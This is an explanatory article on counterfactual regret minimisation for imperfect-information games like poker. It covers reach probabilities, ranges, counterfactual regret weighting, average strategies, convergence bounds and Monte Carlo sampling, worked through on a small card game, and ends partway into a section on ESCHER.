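# Reach probabilities in counterfactual regret minimisation, and the ranges that replace them in subgame solving

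## Hidden information, reach probabilities and subgames

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is an algorithm for computing strategies in games with hidden information, such as poker. It works by self-play, in which a program plays the game against itself many times and, at each decision, shifts towards the actions that would have done better so far. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced it in this form in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. They used it to solve simplified versions of two-player limit Texas hold'em with up to 10¹² states, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could handle.

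Many games are still too large to solve in one piece. Two-player no-limit hold'em, for example, has 10¹⁶¹ decision points (Brown and Sandholm, 2017, *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*). Solvers usually compute a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then re-solve the part the players have reached in finer detail during play. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, say this second step made the central difference in superhuman play at no-limit hold'em and at dark chess, a form of chess in which each player sees only part of the board. But CFR multiplies its values by the probabilities of earlier moves, and those moves are missing when a solver starts partway through the game.

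### Histories, infosets and strategies

A history is the full sequence of moves, by players and by chance, from the start of the game to a given point. Chance counts as an extra player that deals the cards or rolls the dice, with probabilities fixed by the rules. Together the histories form a tree with payoffs at its ends. If everyone can see the whole history, as in chess or Go, solving the game is simple in principle. Backward induction, described in *Lecture Note 6* (Kroer, 2022), finds a decision after which the game ends whatever the player does, replaces that decision with the payoff of its best action, and repeats until only the root remains. This is impractical for large games such as chess, whose tree has something like 10⁴⁵ nodes.

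This method fails when information is hidden, because the player to move may not know which history has occurred. An information set, or infoset, consists of all the histories that one player cannot tell apart. A poker player holding two kings straight after the deal is in the same infoset whatever the opponent holds, so they must act the same way in every case. A player's behaviour strategy assigns a probability to each available action at each of their infosets.

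The following game is small enough to work out by hand. It uses the deal from 1-Card Poker, a toy game in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011).

- Chance deals player 1 a card, A or B, and player 2 a card, X or Y. All four pairs are equally likely, and each player sees only their own card.
- Player 1 exits, which ends the game with a payoff of 0.2, or enters.
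- If player 1 enters, player 2 stops the game for a payoff of 0, or continues.
- If player 2 continues, player 1 chooses L or R. L wins 4 against X and loses 1 against Y. R pays 0.

All payoffs are to player 1, and player 2 gets the negative. Suppose that player 1 enters with probability 1 when holding A and 0.25 when holding B, and that player 2 continues with probability 0.5 when holding X and 1 when holding Y. Strategies like these turn up partway through a run of CFR. They are not good, because player 2 risks losing 4 by continuing with X when it could stop and lose nothing. No payoff depends on whether player 1 holds A or B. The two cards differ only in how often player 1 enters with them, which will make it easy to see how player 1's own earlier play affects a calculation.

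The game has two players and is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. All equilibria of such a game have the same expected payoff, called the value of the game, and an equilibrium strategy earns at least that much on average against any opponent. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent. The exploitability of a strategy is how much more it loses to a best response than an equilibrium strategy would, so it is zero exactly when the strategy belongs to an equilibrium. The value of a large poker game may be unknown, but if the players swap seats after each hand, the value of a pair of hands is zero. Johanson and colleagues therefore measure an agent's exploitability as its average loss to a best response over the two seats.

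Much of what follows also depends on the assumption of perfect recall, which means that no player ever forgets what they did or saw. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2014) defines this precisely as the condition that any two histories in a player's infoset contain the same sequence of that player's earlier infosets and actions.

Perfect recall also makes behaviour strategies sufficient. A player could instead use a mixed strategy, drawing a complete plan at random before the game, with one action for every infoset. In the small game, Player 1 has four infosets (two decisions with each card) with two actions at each, and therefore sixteen plans. Forty such infosets would give about a trillion. By Kuhn's theorem of 1953, which *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) restates, the two kinds of strategy can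 produce the same distributions over outcomes under perfect recall, so it is enough to store one distribution per infoset.

### The reach of a history

The reach probability of a history is the probability that play arrives there, which is the product of the probabilities of all the moves along the way. Each move belongs to player 1, to player 2 or to chance, so the product splits into three factors:

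P(h) = P₁(h) × P₂(h) × P_c(h)

*Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues, 2019) interprets the factor P₁(h) as the probability of reaching h if player 2 and chance always take the actions that lead there, so it depends only on player 1's choices. When the values being computed are player 1's, P₁ is the own reach.

In the small game, four histories lead to player 1's last choice, one for each pair of cards:

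| Cards | Chance | Player 1 enters | Player 2 continues | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, X | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| A, Y | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B, X | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.03125 |
| B, Y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.0625 |

The four probabilities add up to 0.46875, so a little under half of all games get this far. The rest end earlier, with player 1 exiting in 0.375 of all games and player 2 stopping the game in 0.15625.

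When player 1 holds A, they cannot tell the first row of the table from the second, and their own reach is 1 in both. When they hold B, they cannot tell the third row from the fourth, and their own reach is 0.25 in both. In every game with perfect recall, a player's own reach is the same for all histories in one of that player's infosets. Those histories contain the same earlier infosets and actions of that player, and a behaviour strategy assigns one probability to each action at each infoset, so own reach is the product of the same probabilities. Own reach is therefore defined for an infoset as well as for a history.

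The opponent's factor can differ between histories in the same infoset. In player 1's infoset for A, player 2's factor is 0.5 in one history and 1 in the other, because player 2 acted on a card that player 1 could not see. The same is true with the players swapped. In the two histories with X, player 2's own factor is 0.5 in both, while player 1's factor is 1 in one and 0.25 in the other.

The argument requires perfect recall. If player 1 forgot their card after entering, all four histories would fall into one infoset. Player 1's own reach would be 1 in two of them and 0.25 in the other two, so no single value would hold for the whole infoset.

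The own-reach factor is also useful outside CFR. In the sequence form, a representation of strategies that Kroer sets out, the unknowns are products of a player's own action probabilities instead of the individual probabilities. A player may act more than once before reaching a payoff. For example, Player 1's probability of entering with B and then choosing L is a product of two action probabilities, and an expected payoff containing such products is awkward to optimise. If the whole product is treated as one unknown, each payoff has a single factor from each player, so the expected payoff is linear in either player's unknowns while the other's stay fixed. CFR keeps a player's own reach separate from the other reach factors because its counterfactual values and regrets exclude the player's own reach.

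### Public states and subgames

A public state consists of all the histories consistent with what every player can see. For example, if player 1 enters and player 2 continues, an onlooker who has seen no cards knows that one of four histories has occurred, and those four make up the public state at player 1's last choice. In poker, a public state corresponds to a sequence of bets and the face-up cards.

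As *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (2019) points out, the traditional description of a game tree covers neither public information nor what a player knows while someone else is moving. Burch and colleagues address the second gap by extending infosets to the other player's turns. Two histories count as the same for an inactive player if that player has been through the same infosets and taken the same actions in both. Public states can still be chosen in different ways. *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (2018) notes that one general definition would allow a single public state for the entire game, which is valid but useless. The finest possible division is the useful one, but it can be hard to find.

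In chess, a subgame is a subtree, meaning a position and everything that can follow it. In the small game, the best choice in the subtree that starts from the deal of A and X is L, which wins 4. In the subtree for A and Y, the best choice is R, because L loses 1. Player 1 cannot tell the two deals apart, so they cannot choose L after one and R after the other.

A subgame therefore has to contain whole infosets, so including one history can force the inclusion of others. If a subgame includes A,X, it must also include A,Y, which is in the same infoset for player 1. It must then include B,Y, because player 2, holding Y, cannot tell A,Y from B,Y, and also B,X, which is in the same player 1 infoset as B,Y. The smallest subgame around any one of these histories has all four at its root. Burch and colleagues define a subgame as a forest of trees, closed under later moves and under the extended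 infosets of every player. The trunk is the part of the game above the subgames, which here consists of the deal, player 1's choice to enter or exit and player 2's choice to stop or continue. A subgame in the ordinary sense includes all of a public state, although Kubíček and colleagues note that some recent methods work with only part of one.

Cutting a game up like this saves a great deal of memory where it works. In a perfect-information game with S states, a cut halfway down leaves a trunk and subgames that each have on the order of √S states, and a solver can handle them one at a time. When Burch and colleagues wrote in 2014, checkers, with 5 × 10²⁰ states, had already been solved by decomposition, but limit hold'em had not been solved, even though it is smaller, with 9 × 10¹⁷ states. By 2017 Brown and Sandholm could report that limit hold'em was essentially solved, by a solver that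 treated the game as a whole.

A subgame that is closed under infosets still depends on the trunk. Let p be the probability, at player 1's last choice, that player 2 holds X. The expected payoff of L is then 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1, which beats R only if p is above 0.2. Under the strategies in the table, p is one third whichever card player 1 holds, so L has an expected payoff of two thirds. If player 2 had continued with X only one time in ten, p would be one eleventh, L would lose about 0.55 on average and R would be the better choice. The cards, moves and payoffs inside the subgame are the same in both cases.

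The best strategy in a subgame can also depend on a part of the game that play never enters. Brown and Sandholm show this with a game called Coin Toss. Player 1 alone sees a coin land, and then either sells it or plays on. Selling is worth 0.50 dollars on average after heads and −0.50 after tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses the side, and player 1 loses a dollar on a correct guess and wins a dollar on a wrong one. Player 2's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time. Playing on is then worth as much to player 1 as selling, after either side, and player 1 averages zero. If the two selling values are swapped, player 2 should guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the guessing subgame has not changed.

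### Ranges

Solving the subgame requires at least the reach of each history at its root. Listing these reaches individually is redundant, because each player's factor depends only on that player's own infoset. A range instead lists one player's reach probabilities over the private information they could hold at a public state. In the small game, player 1's range is 1 for A and 0.25 for B, and player 2's is 0.5 for X and 1 for Y. Multiplying an entry from each range by the chance factor of 0.25, which comes from the rules, gives the reaches in the table.

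The saving is large in Texas hold'em. Each player has at most 1,326 possible two-card hands, so two ranges contain at most 2,652 numbers, whereas there are more than 1.6 million ways to pair the two players' hands before any cards are face up.

Authors define "range" differently. Kovařík and colleagues use it for both players' reach factors, which need not sum to one, as do Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues (2023) in *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games*. Both papers use "joint range" for the reach of each whole history, which is the product of all the factors. Dividing the four reaches in the table by their total of 0.46875 gives a normalised joint range of 4/15, 8/15, 1/15 and 2/15. In *DeepStack*, which describes a poker program, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) define a range as a probability distribution over a player's possible hands once play has reached the public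 state, so it sums to one.

In the small game the normalised ranges are 0.8 and 0.2 for player 1's A and B, and one third and two thirds for player 2's X and Y. Because every pair of cards is equally likely, each normalised range is just the plain range divided by its sum. The conversion is more complicated in poker, where one player's cards rule out some of the other's. Normalising also discards the sums, 1.25 and 1.5, so the normalised ranges show how much more often a player reaches this point with one card than with another, but not how often the player reaches it with either.

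## Why CFR weights regret by the other players' reach

CFR works by reducing regret, which measures in hindsight how much better a player could have done. Suppose two players play the same game T times, with strategies that may change from one round to the next. Player 1's regret compares what they earned with what the best single strategy would have earned against the same opponent strategies:

R₁ = max over s of Σₜ [u₁(s, σ₂ᵗ) − u₁(σ₁ᵗ, σ₂ᵗ)]

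Here σ₁ᵗ and σ₂ᵗ are the players' strategies in round t, u₁ is player 1's expected payoff, and s is a strategy for the whole game. Player 1's average regret is R₁ divided by T. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium if both average regrets go to zero.

A player who chooses repeatedly from a short list of actions can use a learning rule that drives average regret to zero. Applying such a rule directly to a game would require listing every complete plan for playing it, and all but the smallest games have too many. CFR instead runs a separate learner at each infoset to choose among the actions available there. The learners' payoffs must be defined so that low regret at every infoset adds up to low regret for the whole strategy. Zinkevich and colleagues showed that counterfactual values meet this requirement.

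### Counterfactual values and regrets

For player 1, the counterfactual reach of a history h is its reach probability with player 1's own factor left out:

C(h) = P₂(h) × P_c(h)

This is the probability of arriving at h if player 1 makes every move that leads there. The counterfactual reach of an infoset, C(I), is the sum of C(h) over its histories. Let u(h) be player 1's expected payoff from h onwards under the current strategies. Then the infoset value V(I) and the counterfactual value v(I) are:

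V(I) = Σₕ C(h) u(h) / C(I)

v(I) = C(I) × V(I) = Σₕ C(h) u(h)

The infoset value is player 1's expected payoff given that play has reached I. Using the full reach instead of C(h) would give the same value, because player 1's own reach is equal at every history in I and cancels from the fraction. The counterfactual value also depends on how often the actions of player 2 and chance allow play to reach I.

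If player 2 never makes the moves that lead to I, the formula for V(I) gives zero divided by zero, while v(I) is zero. Kovařík and colleagues consider this the main advantage of counterfactual values. The drawback, in their view, is that these values have no clear intuitive meaning unless the counterfactual reach is 1, as it is at the start of the game.

Write v(I, a) for the counterfactual value if player 1 takes action a at I and follows the current strategy afterwards. In iteration t, the regret for a changes by

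rᵗ(I, a) = vᵗ(I, a) − vᵗ(I) = Cᵗ(I) × [Vᵗ(I, a) − Vᵗ(I)]

and R(I, a) is the total of these changes so far. Zinkevich and colleagues use the form on the right. What they call counterfactual utility is the infoset value, and the weight C(I) appears beside it as a separate factor. They also divide by T, and define the immediate counterfactual regret of an infoset as the result for its best action:

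R_imm(I) = (1/T) × max over a of Σₜ Cᵗ(I) × [Vᵗ(I, a) − Vᵗ(I)]

Later papers usually include the weight in the value and keep a plain total of the regrets. This doesn't change the strategies, because the next step uses only the ratios between regrets.

### One iteration

In a doctoral thesis on CFR, Burch (2017) divides an iteration into four steps: compute each player's strategy from the regrets, add it to the average, compute the counterfactual values, and update the regrets. A program can do most of this in a single walk through the game tree.

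On the way down, the program multiplies the probability of each move into the factor of whoever made it. Every history therefore receives player 1's, player 2's and chance's factors separately. When the walk reaches the end of a game, the program multiplies player 1's payoff by P₂ × P_c, and player 2's payoff by P₁ × P_c. On the way back up, it adds these weighted payoffs together to get the counterfactual values. The differences between them update the regrets, and regret matching turns the regrets into the next strategy:

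σᵗ⁺¹(I, a) = R⁺(I, a) / Σ_b R⁺(I, b)

R⁺ is the regret if it is positive and zero otherwise. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

For example, in the small game with cards A, B, X and Y, player 1 again enters with probability 1 when holding A and 0.25 when holding B, and player 2 continues with probability 0.5 when holding X and 1 when holding Y. Suppose also that player 1 chooses L and R equally often at the last choice.

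At the last choice with A, the two histories have counterfactual reach 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 (against X) and 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 (against Y). L wins 4 against X and loses 1 against Y, so its counterfactual value is 0.125 × 4 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. R is worth 0. Playing L and R half the time each gives 0.125, so the regret for L rises by 0.125 and the regret for R falls by the same amount. With B, these numbers are all the same, although player 1 gets there only a quarter as often.

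One decision earlier, player 1 holds A and can exit or enter. Half of all deals give player 1 an A, so exiting has a counterfactual value of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Entering leads either to player 2 stopping, which pays 0, or to the last choice, which has a counterfactual value of 0.125. Entering is therefore worth 0 + 0.125 = 0.125. The full set of results is:

| Infoset | Counterfactual reach | Counterfactual values of actions | Value under current strategy | Change in regrets |
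|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, last choice, A | 0.375 | L 0.25, R 0 | 0.125 | L +0.125, R −0.125 |
| Player 1, last choice, B | 0.375 | L 0.25, R 0 | 0.125 | L +0.125, R −0.125 |
| Player 1, first choice, A | 0.5 | enter 0.125, exit 0.1 | 0.125 | enter 0, exit −0.025 |
| Player 1, first choice, B | 0.5 | enter 0.125, exit 0.1 | 0.10625 | enter +0.01875, exit −0.00625 |
| Player 2, X | 0.3125 | continue −0.625, stop 0 | −0.3125 | continue −0.3125, stop +0.3125 |
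| Player 2, Y | 0.3125 | continue 0.15625, stop 0 | 0.15625 | continue 0, stop −0.15625 |

The values at player 1's two first choices add up to 0.23125, player 1's expected payoff in the whole game. The weight in player 2's rows is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.3125, where the second factor in each product is player 1's probability of entering.

Suppose the accumulated regrets with B were 0.01 for entering and 0.03 for exiting before this iteration. Regret matching then gives the entry probability of 0.25. After the iteration, the regrets are 0.02875 and 0.02375, so player 1 enters with B about 55% of the time in the next one.

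Sampled versions of CFR visit only part of the game tree on each iteration, but *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* shows that their regret updates match those of full CFR in expectation.

### How values add up the tree

The value of entering in the example was the plain sum of the counterfactual values of what could follow. This holds in general. If J stands for the infosets where player 1 may act next after taking a at I, and e(I, a) is the counterfactual value of games that end before player 1 acts again, then

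v(I, a) = e(I, a) + Σ_J v(J)

The sum needs no coefficients, because the counterfactual reach of J already includes the probabilities of the moves that player 2 and chance make between I and J. The CFR pseudocode in *Learning in extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) adds the values without weights wherever the player waits for someone else to move.

Infoset values, unlike counterfactual values, need coefficients when they are passed up the tree. After player 1 enters with A, they reach the last choice with probability 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75, which is the coefficient. The infoset value there is 1/3, so entering has an infoset value of 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25. If player 2 continues with X only one time in ten in the next iteration, the coefficient drops to 0.55. Kovařík and colleagues prove both rules. Passing counterfactual values up the tree requires only the strategy of the player whose values they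 are, whereas passing infoset values up also requires the other players' current strategies.

Within a single iteration, a program could use infoset values and multiply by the right coefficient each time. But a learner adds regrets over many iterations, keeping one running total per action. If that total mixes differences from iterations with different coefficients, multiplying it by a single number afterwards cannot correct it.

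An example with two iterations shows the problem. Suppose that in the first iteration an infoset has counterfactual reach 1, and action a's infoset value is 1 higher than action b's. In the second, player 2 has changed strategy, the infoset's counterfactual reach is 0.1, and a's value is 5 lower than b's.

A player who aims for this infoset in both iterations is certain to reach it the first time, and gains 1 by choosing a over b. The second time they reach it with probability 0.1, so choosing a over b loses them 0.5 on average. Over the two iterations a earns 0.5 more than b, which is the weighted sum, 1 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = +0.5. The unweighted sum is 1 − 5 = −4, because it counts the loss of 5 in full although that loss occurs in only one game out of ten. A learner that used the unweighted sum would favour b, the worse choice.

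### From local regrets to whole strategies

The addition rule leads to a short proof that local regrets control the regret of a whole strategy. Fix any strategy s for player 1, and let v_sᵗ(I) be the counterfactual value of I in iteration t if player 1 follows s from I onwards. Let D(I) be the total amount by which s would have beaten the strategies actually used:

D(I) = Σₜ [v_sᵗ(I) − vᵗ(I)]

By the addition rule, following s from I onwards is worth

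v_sᵗ(I) = Σₐ s(I, a) × [eᵗ(I, a) + Σ_J v_sᵗ(J)]

The same rule gives eᵗ(I, a) = vᵗ(I, a) − Σ_J vᵗ(J). Substituting this in separates the benefit of changing the action at I from the benefit of changing later actions:

v_sᵗ(I) = Σₐ s(I, a) × [vᵗ(I, a) + Σ_J (v_sᵗ(J) − vᵗ(J))]

Now subtract vᵗ(I) from both sides and add up over all the iterations. The differences at I become the stored regrets, and the differences at each J become D(J):

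D(I) = Σₐ s(I, a) × [R(I, a) + Σ_J D(J)]

This step depends on the differences having no coefficients. With infoset values, each difference at J would be multiplied by a coefficient specific to its iteration, so the sum over iterations would not equal D(J).

The equation for D(I) contains the same quantity one decision later, so it can be applied repeatedly until the game ends. Each application multiplies in one more of player 1's action probabilities under s, and together they make up the own reach of each infoset under s, written P₁ˢ(I). Starting from player 1's first decisions, the total advantage of s over the strategies actually used is therefore

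Σ_I P₁ˢ(I) × Σₐ s(I, a) R(I, a)

The average of the regrets at an infoset is no larger than the biggest of them, and P₁ˢ(I) lies between 0 and 1. Replacing each infoset's term by its largest regret, or by zero if that is negative, can only increase the sum. This holds for every s, including the best one, so

R₁ ≤ Σ_I max(0, maxₐ R(I, a))

Dividing by T gives the theorem of Zinkevich and colleagues that the average regret is at most the sum of the positive immediate counterfactual regrets. Kroer proves it by a similar recursion, and Farina states it for any learner that keeps its own regret low, such as regret matching. The theorem requires perfect recall, and *Lecture 14—Learning in Extensive Form Games* (Sakos, 2025) also requires it for the convergence result. Without perfect recall, a player's own reach might differ between histories in the same infoset, and the infosets would not form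 a tree along which to apply the equation.

The exact formula holds in the example. Let s be the strategy of entering with both cards and then choosing L. It would earn 0.5 on average, 0.26875 more than the 0.23125 player 1 currently earns. In the table, the regret changes for the actions that s takes are 0 for entering with A, 0.01875 for entering with B, and 0.125 for choosing L with each card. They add up to 0.26875.

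### Why a player's own reach stays out of regret

The exact formula multiplies each regret by player 1's own reach under s, the strategy being compared, rather than under the strategies player 1 has been using. If it used the reach under those strategies, the regret for L with B would be a quarter as large, since player 1 enters with B a quarter of the time. The four regret changes would then add up to 0.175, less than the 0.26875 that player 1 could gain.

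The error is worse when the player's own reach is zero. Suppose a run has arrived at strategies where player 1 always exits but would choose R after entering, and player 2 would always continue. If player 1 plans to choose R, entering is worth 0 to them and exiting is worth 0.2, so they have no reason to enter. But L would earn 1.5 on average, since it wins 4 half the time and loses 1 the other half.

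If the regret for L were also weighted by player 1's own reach, it would never change, because every update would be multiplied by zero. Player 2's regrets would not change either, since player 2's counterfactual reach includes player 1's probability of entering. Player 1 would keep earning 0.2 when 1.5 was available. With counterfactual weights, the regret for L rises by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 per iteration with each card. Player 1 eventually plans to choose L, which makes entering worth more than exiting, so the strategy at the first decision changes too.

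*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same reason for the weighting, that it keeps updates from vanishing at infosets the player rarely visits. Updates can still vanish where the other players' reach is zero, but the player's actions there could not have affected their payoff in that iteration.

Programs can use this difference to save time. *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (Brown and Sandholm, 2016) explains that a program updating one player's regrets can skip everything below a history that the opponent reaches with probability zero. It cites a thirtyfold improvement in some games. The program can also skip branches that the player's own strategy never enters, but only temporarily, because the regrets there are still changing. It must later make up for the missed iterations, which it can do in one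 pass against the opponent's average strategy over that period.

### Why own reach weights the average

CFR returns the average of the strategies from all the iterations. The strategy in any single iteration may be poor, since regret matching can keep moving between actions while the average settles down. The average at each infoset is

σ̄(I, a) = Σₜ P₁ᵗ(I) σᵗ(I, a) / Σₜ P₁ᵗ(I)

where P₁ᵗ(I) is player 1's own reach in iteration t.

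Suppose player 1's own reach at an infoset is 1 in the first iteration, and they always play L there. In the second iteration their own reach is 0.1, and they always play R. The average strategy, weighted by own reach, plays L with probability 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. An unweighted average would play L half the time.

Picking one of the two strategies by a coin toss before the game and following it throughout gives the weighted figure. If player 1 reaches this infoset, the coin is ten times as likely to have picked the first strategy as the second. Averaging the action probabilities without weights gives a different strategy. Suppose L has a payoff of 1, R has a payoff of 0, and the other players never prevent player 1 from reaching the infoset. The two strategies earn 1 and 0 here, which average 0.5. The weighted average strategy reaches the infoset with probability 0.55 and plays L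 there 10/11 of the time, so it also earns 0.5. If it played L half the time, as the unweighted average does, it would earn only 0.275.

Averaging needs no special weighting in the sequence form, where a strategy is a list of products of a player's own action probabilities. Davis, Waugh and Bowling write the average as the mean of these lists in *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2019). In the example, the entries for reaching the infoset and playing L are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5, and the entries for R are 0 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.05. Converted back to an action probability, L gets 0.5 / 0.55, the same 0.91.

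Expected payoff is linear in these lists, so the average strategy earns exactly the mean of what the individual strategies earn against any fixed opponent. The link between regret and equilibrium depends on this. Player 1's average regret is the payoff of a best response to player 2's average strategy, minus player 1's mean payoff over the run. Player 2's is the same with the roles swapped. When the two are added, the mean payoffs cancel, because one player's gains are the other's losses:

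R₁/T + R₂/T = max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, σ̄₂) − min over s₂ of u₁(σ̄₁, s₂)

The right-hand side is the sum of the two average strategies' exploitabilities. If both average regrets are at most ε, neither player can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy.

This argument assumes that both players' regrets refer to the same pairs of strategies. Many implementations update the players in turn, so player 2 responds to a strategy player 1 has just adopted. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) describes an earlier example in which updating in turn leaves both players with zero regret and a highly exploitable average strategy profile. The equation then needs an extra term for how much each update improves a player's strategy. The paper proves that CFR's updates improve the strategy, so CFR still converges.

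### The bound and its rate

What remains is to show that regret matching keeps the regrets at each infoset small. The changes in regret in any iteration, averaged with the probabilities of the actions, come to zero, because v(I) is itself the average of the values v(I, a). Regret matching makes those probabilities proportional to the positive regrets, so

Σₐ R⁺(I, a) × r(I, a) = 0

For entering and exiting with B, this is 0.01 × 0.01875 − 0.03 × 0.00625 = 0. Expanding the sum of the squared positive regrets after an update gives the old sum, a cross term that is zero by the equation above, and the squares of the changes. Counterfactual reach never exceeds 1, so no change is larger than Δ, the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. With |A| actions, the sum of squares therefore grows by at most |A|Δ² per iteration. After T iterations it is at most T|A|Δ², so no regret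 can be larger than Δ√(|A|T).

Adding this up over player 1's infosets and dividing by T gives the bound of Zinkevich and colleagues:

R₁/T ≤ Δ × |I₁| × √|A₁| / √T

where |I₁| is the number of player 1's infosets and |A₁| is the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving the bound takes four times as many iterations. CFR stores only a regret and an average for each action at each infoset, so its memory grows with the size of a strategy rather than the number of complete plans.

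The bound is very loose in large games, partly because it allows every infoset to have a counterfactual reach of 1 at once. A plan that chooses one action at every infoset has an own reach of either 0 or 1, so the exact formula counts only the infosets that the plan can reach. Among those that follow the same number of the player's own moves, the counterfactual reaches sum to at most 1, because a single game can pass through only one of them. For n such infosets, the combined bound therefore grows with √n instead of n.

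Gibson, Burch and colleagues used the exact formula to tighten the regret bound in *Efficient Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization in Games with Many Player Actions*, and Burch tightened it further in his thesis. For two-player limit hold'em, Burch calculates that grouping infosets by depth limits the first player's total regret after T iterations to about 112 million × √T big blinds (a big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). Grouping them by the cards dealt as well reduces this to 4,230 × √T. Since regret can grow by at most 48 big blinds per iteration, even the better bound is uninformative until iteration 7,767, and the weaker one for more than five trillion iterations.

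CFR converges much faster than these figures suggest. Zinkevich and colleagues ran a version that samples the cards on a simplified limit hold'em with 57 million infosets. The strategy's exploitability within that game was below 13 thousandths of a small bet per hand after 200 million iterations, and 2.2 thousandths after 2 billion. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. Ten times as many iterations reduced exploitability by a factor of nearly six, compared with about three at a rate of 1/√T.

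*Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) notes that CFR and its variant CFR+ often do much better than their worst-case guarantees. CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero after every update, so an action that has done badly can recover quickly. In practice, the error of CFR+ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*.

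If an adversary can choose the payoffs, no learner can guarantee total regret that grows more slowly than √T. In self-play the payoffs come from another learner, so better guarantees are possible. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) gives the first proof that a form of CFR can keep total regret below a constant in zero-sum games, so that average regret falls in proportion to 1/T. It changes the learner at each infoset but keeps the decomposition of the whole strategy's regret into a weighted sum of local regrets.

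## Whether CFR can use a different weight

CFR's proof multiplies every regret by the counterfactual reach of its infoset. Some changes to that weight make no difference, others invalidate the proof, and some newer algorithms converge without the weight.

### The scaling rule

Suppose a program multiplies every regret at one infoset by the same positive number k, in every iteration. Regret matching then gives

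kR⁺(I, a) / Σ_b kR⁺(I, b) = R⁺(I, a) / Σ_b R⁺(I, b)

so the strategy stays the same. The number may differ from one infoset to another, because each learner compares only its own actions. Two runs of CFR that differ only in such constants play identically throughout. They start with the same strategies, and as long as they have agreed so far, their stored regrets are proportional at every infoset, so they also agree in the next iteration. CFR+ behaves in the same way, since resetting a negative total to zero works the same at any scale.

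A factor that changes between iterations can reverse the learner's preference. In the earlier two-iteration example, the weighted differences between actions a and b were +1 and −0.5. Multiplying both by 10 gives +10 and −5, which keeps a ahead, but multiplying only the second by 10 gives +1 and −5, which puts b ahead. A program that divides by counterfactual reach multiplies only the second difference by 10, because the reach was 1 in the first iteration and 0.1 in the second.

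The guarantee can still hold if the factor changes between iterations, provided every infoset has the same factor within each iteration. For example, weighting iteration t by t makes the poor early strategies count for less. The decomposition proof then applies to the weighted sums, and the average strategy must use the same extra weights.

Some learners other than regret matching, such as Hedge, change their strategy when all the regrets at an infoset are multiplied by a constant. Hedge plays each action with probability proportional to exp(ηR), where R is the action's regret and η is a step size. If two actions have regrets of 2 and 1, regret matching plays the better one two thirds of the time, and still does if both regrets triple. Hedge with η = 1 plays it 73% of the time before the change and 95% after. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) gives a regret bound for CFR with Hedge at every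 infoset, using a step size fixed in advance from the numbers of actions and iterations. Multiplying the regrets at an infoset by 0.01 has the same effect as making that step size a hundred times smaller, so Hedge would react far more slowly there.

### How sampling supplies the weight

Full CFR computes counterfactual reach as it walks the tree. The sampled versions, called Monte Carlo CFR, can get this weight from how often they visit an infoset.

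In outcome sampling, its most extreme variant, an iteration plays a single game from start to finish. When the program updates player 1, it draws the moves of player 2 and chance from their actual probabilities, and player 1's moves from a sampling policy that tries every action. Let Q₁(I) be player 1's own reach under this policy. The game passes through I with probability Q₁(I) × C(I). Infosets that player 2 and chance rarely allow therefore get few updates, which supplies the factor C(I) without any calculation. The program only has to remove Q₁(I), which it does by dividing. For a game that ends at z, McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *ESCHER*, give the estimate as

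v̂(I) = [1 / Q₁(I)] × [P₁(I→z) / Q₁(I→z)] × u(z)

Here P₁(I→z) and Q₁(I→z) are the probabilities of player 1's remaining moves under the current strategy and under the sampling policy. Infosets that the game did not reach get an estimate of zero. This correction for the sampling probabilities is called importance sampling.

Suppose the sampling policy in the small game enters with B a quarter of the time. Player 1's last choice with B then comes up in 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.09375 of the sampled games. Each visit counts four times, which gives 4 × 0.09375 = 0.375, the counterfactual reach of that infoset.

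The estimates are correct on average, but they can vary very widely. If player 1 makes twenty two-way choices and the sampling policy picks each option with probability 1/2, Q₁ at any one infoset that follows is about one in a million. Nearly every sampled game misses that infoset and adds nothing to its estimate, while the rare game that reaches it adds a payoff multiplied by about a million.

External sampling avoids the division. It tries all of player 1's actions and samples only the moves of player 2 and chance, so it visits I with probability C(I). But according to *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024), each iteration visits about the square root of the game's size. Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, has a tree of about 10⁵³⁵ nodes, so external sampling would visit more than 10²⁰⁰ infosets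 per iteration, while a single sampled game visits at most 4,000.

### A fixed sampling policy

ESCHER (McAleer et al.) samples single games but does not divide by Q₁(I). It can omit the division because the updating player's sampling policy stays fixed for the entire run. The opponent still plays their current strategy.

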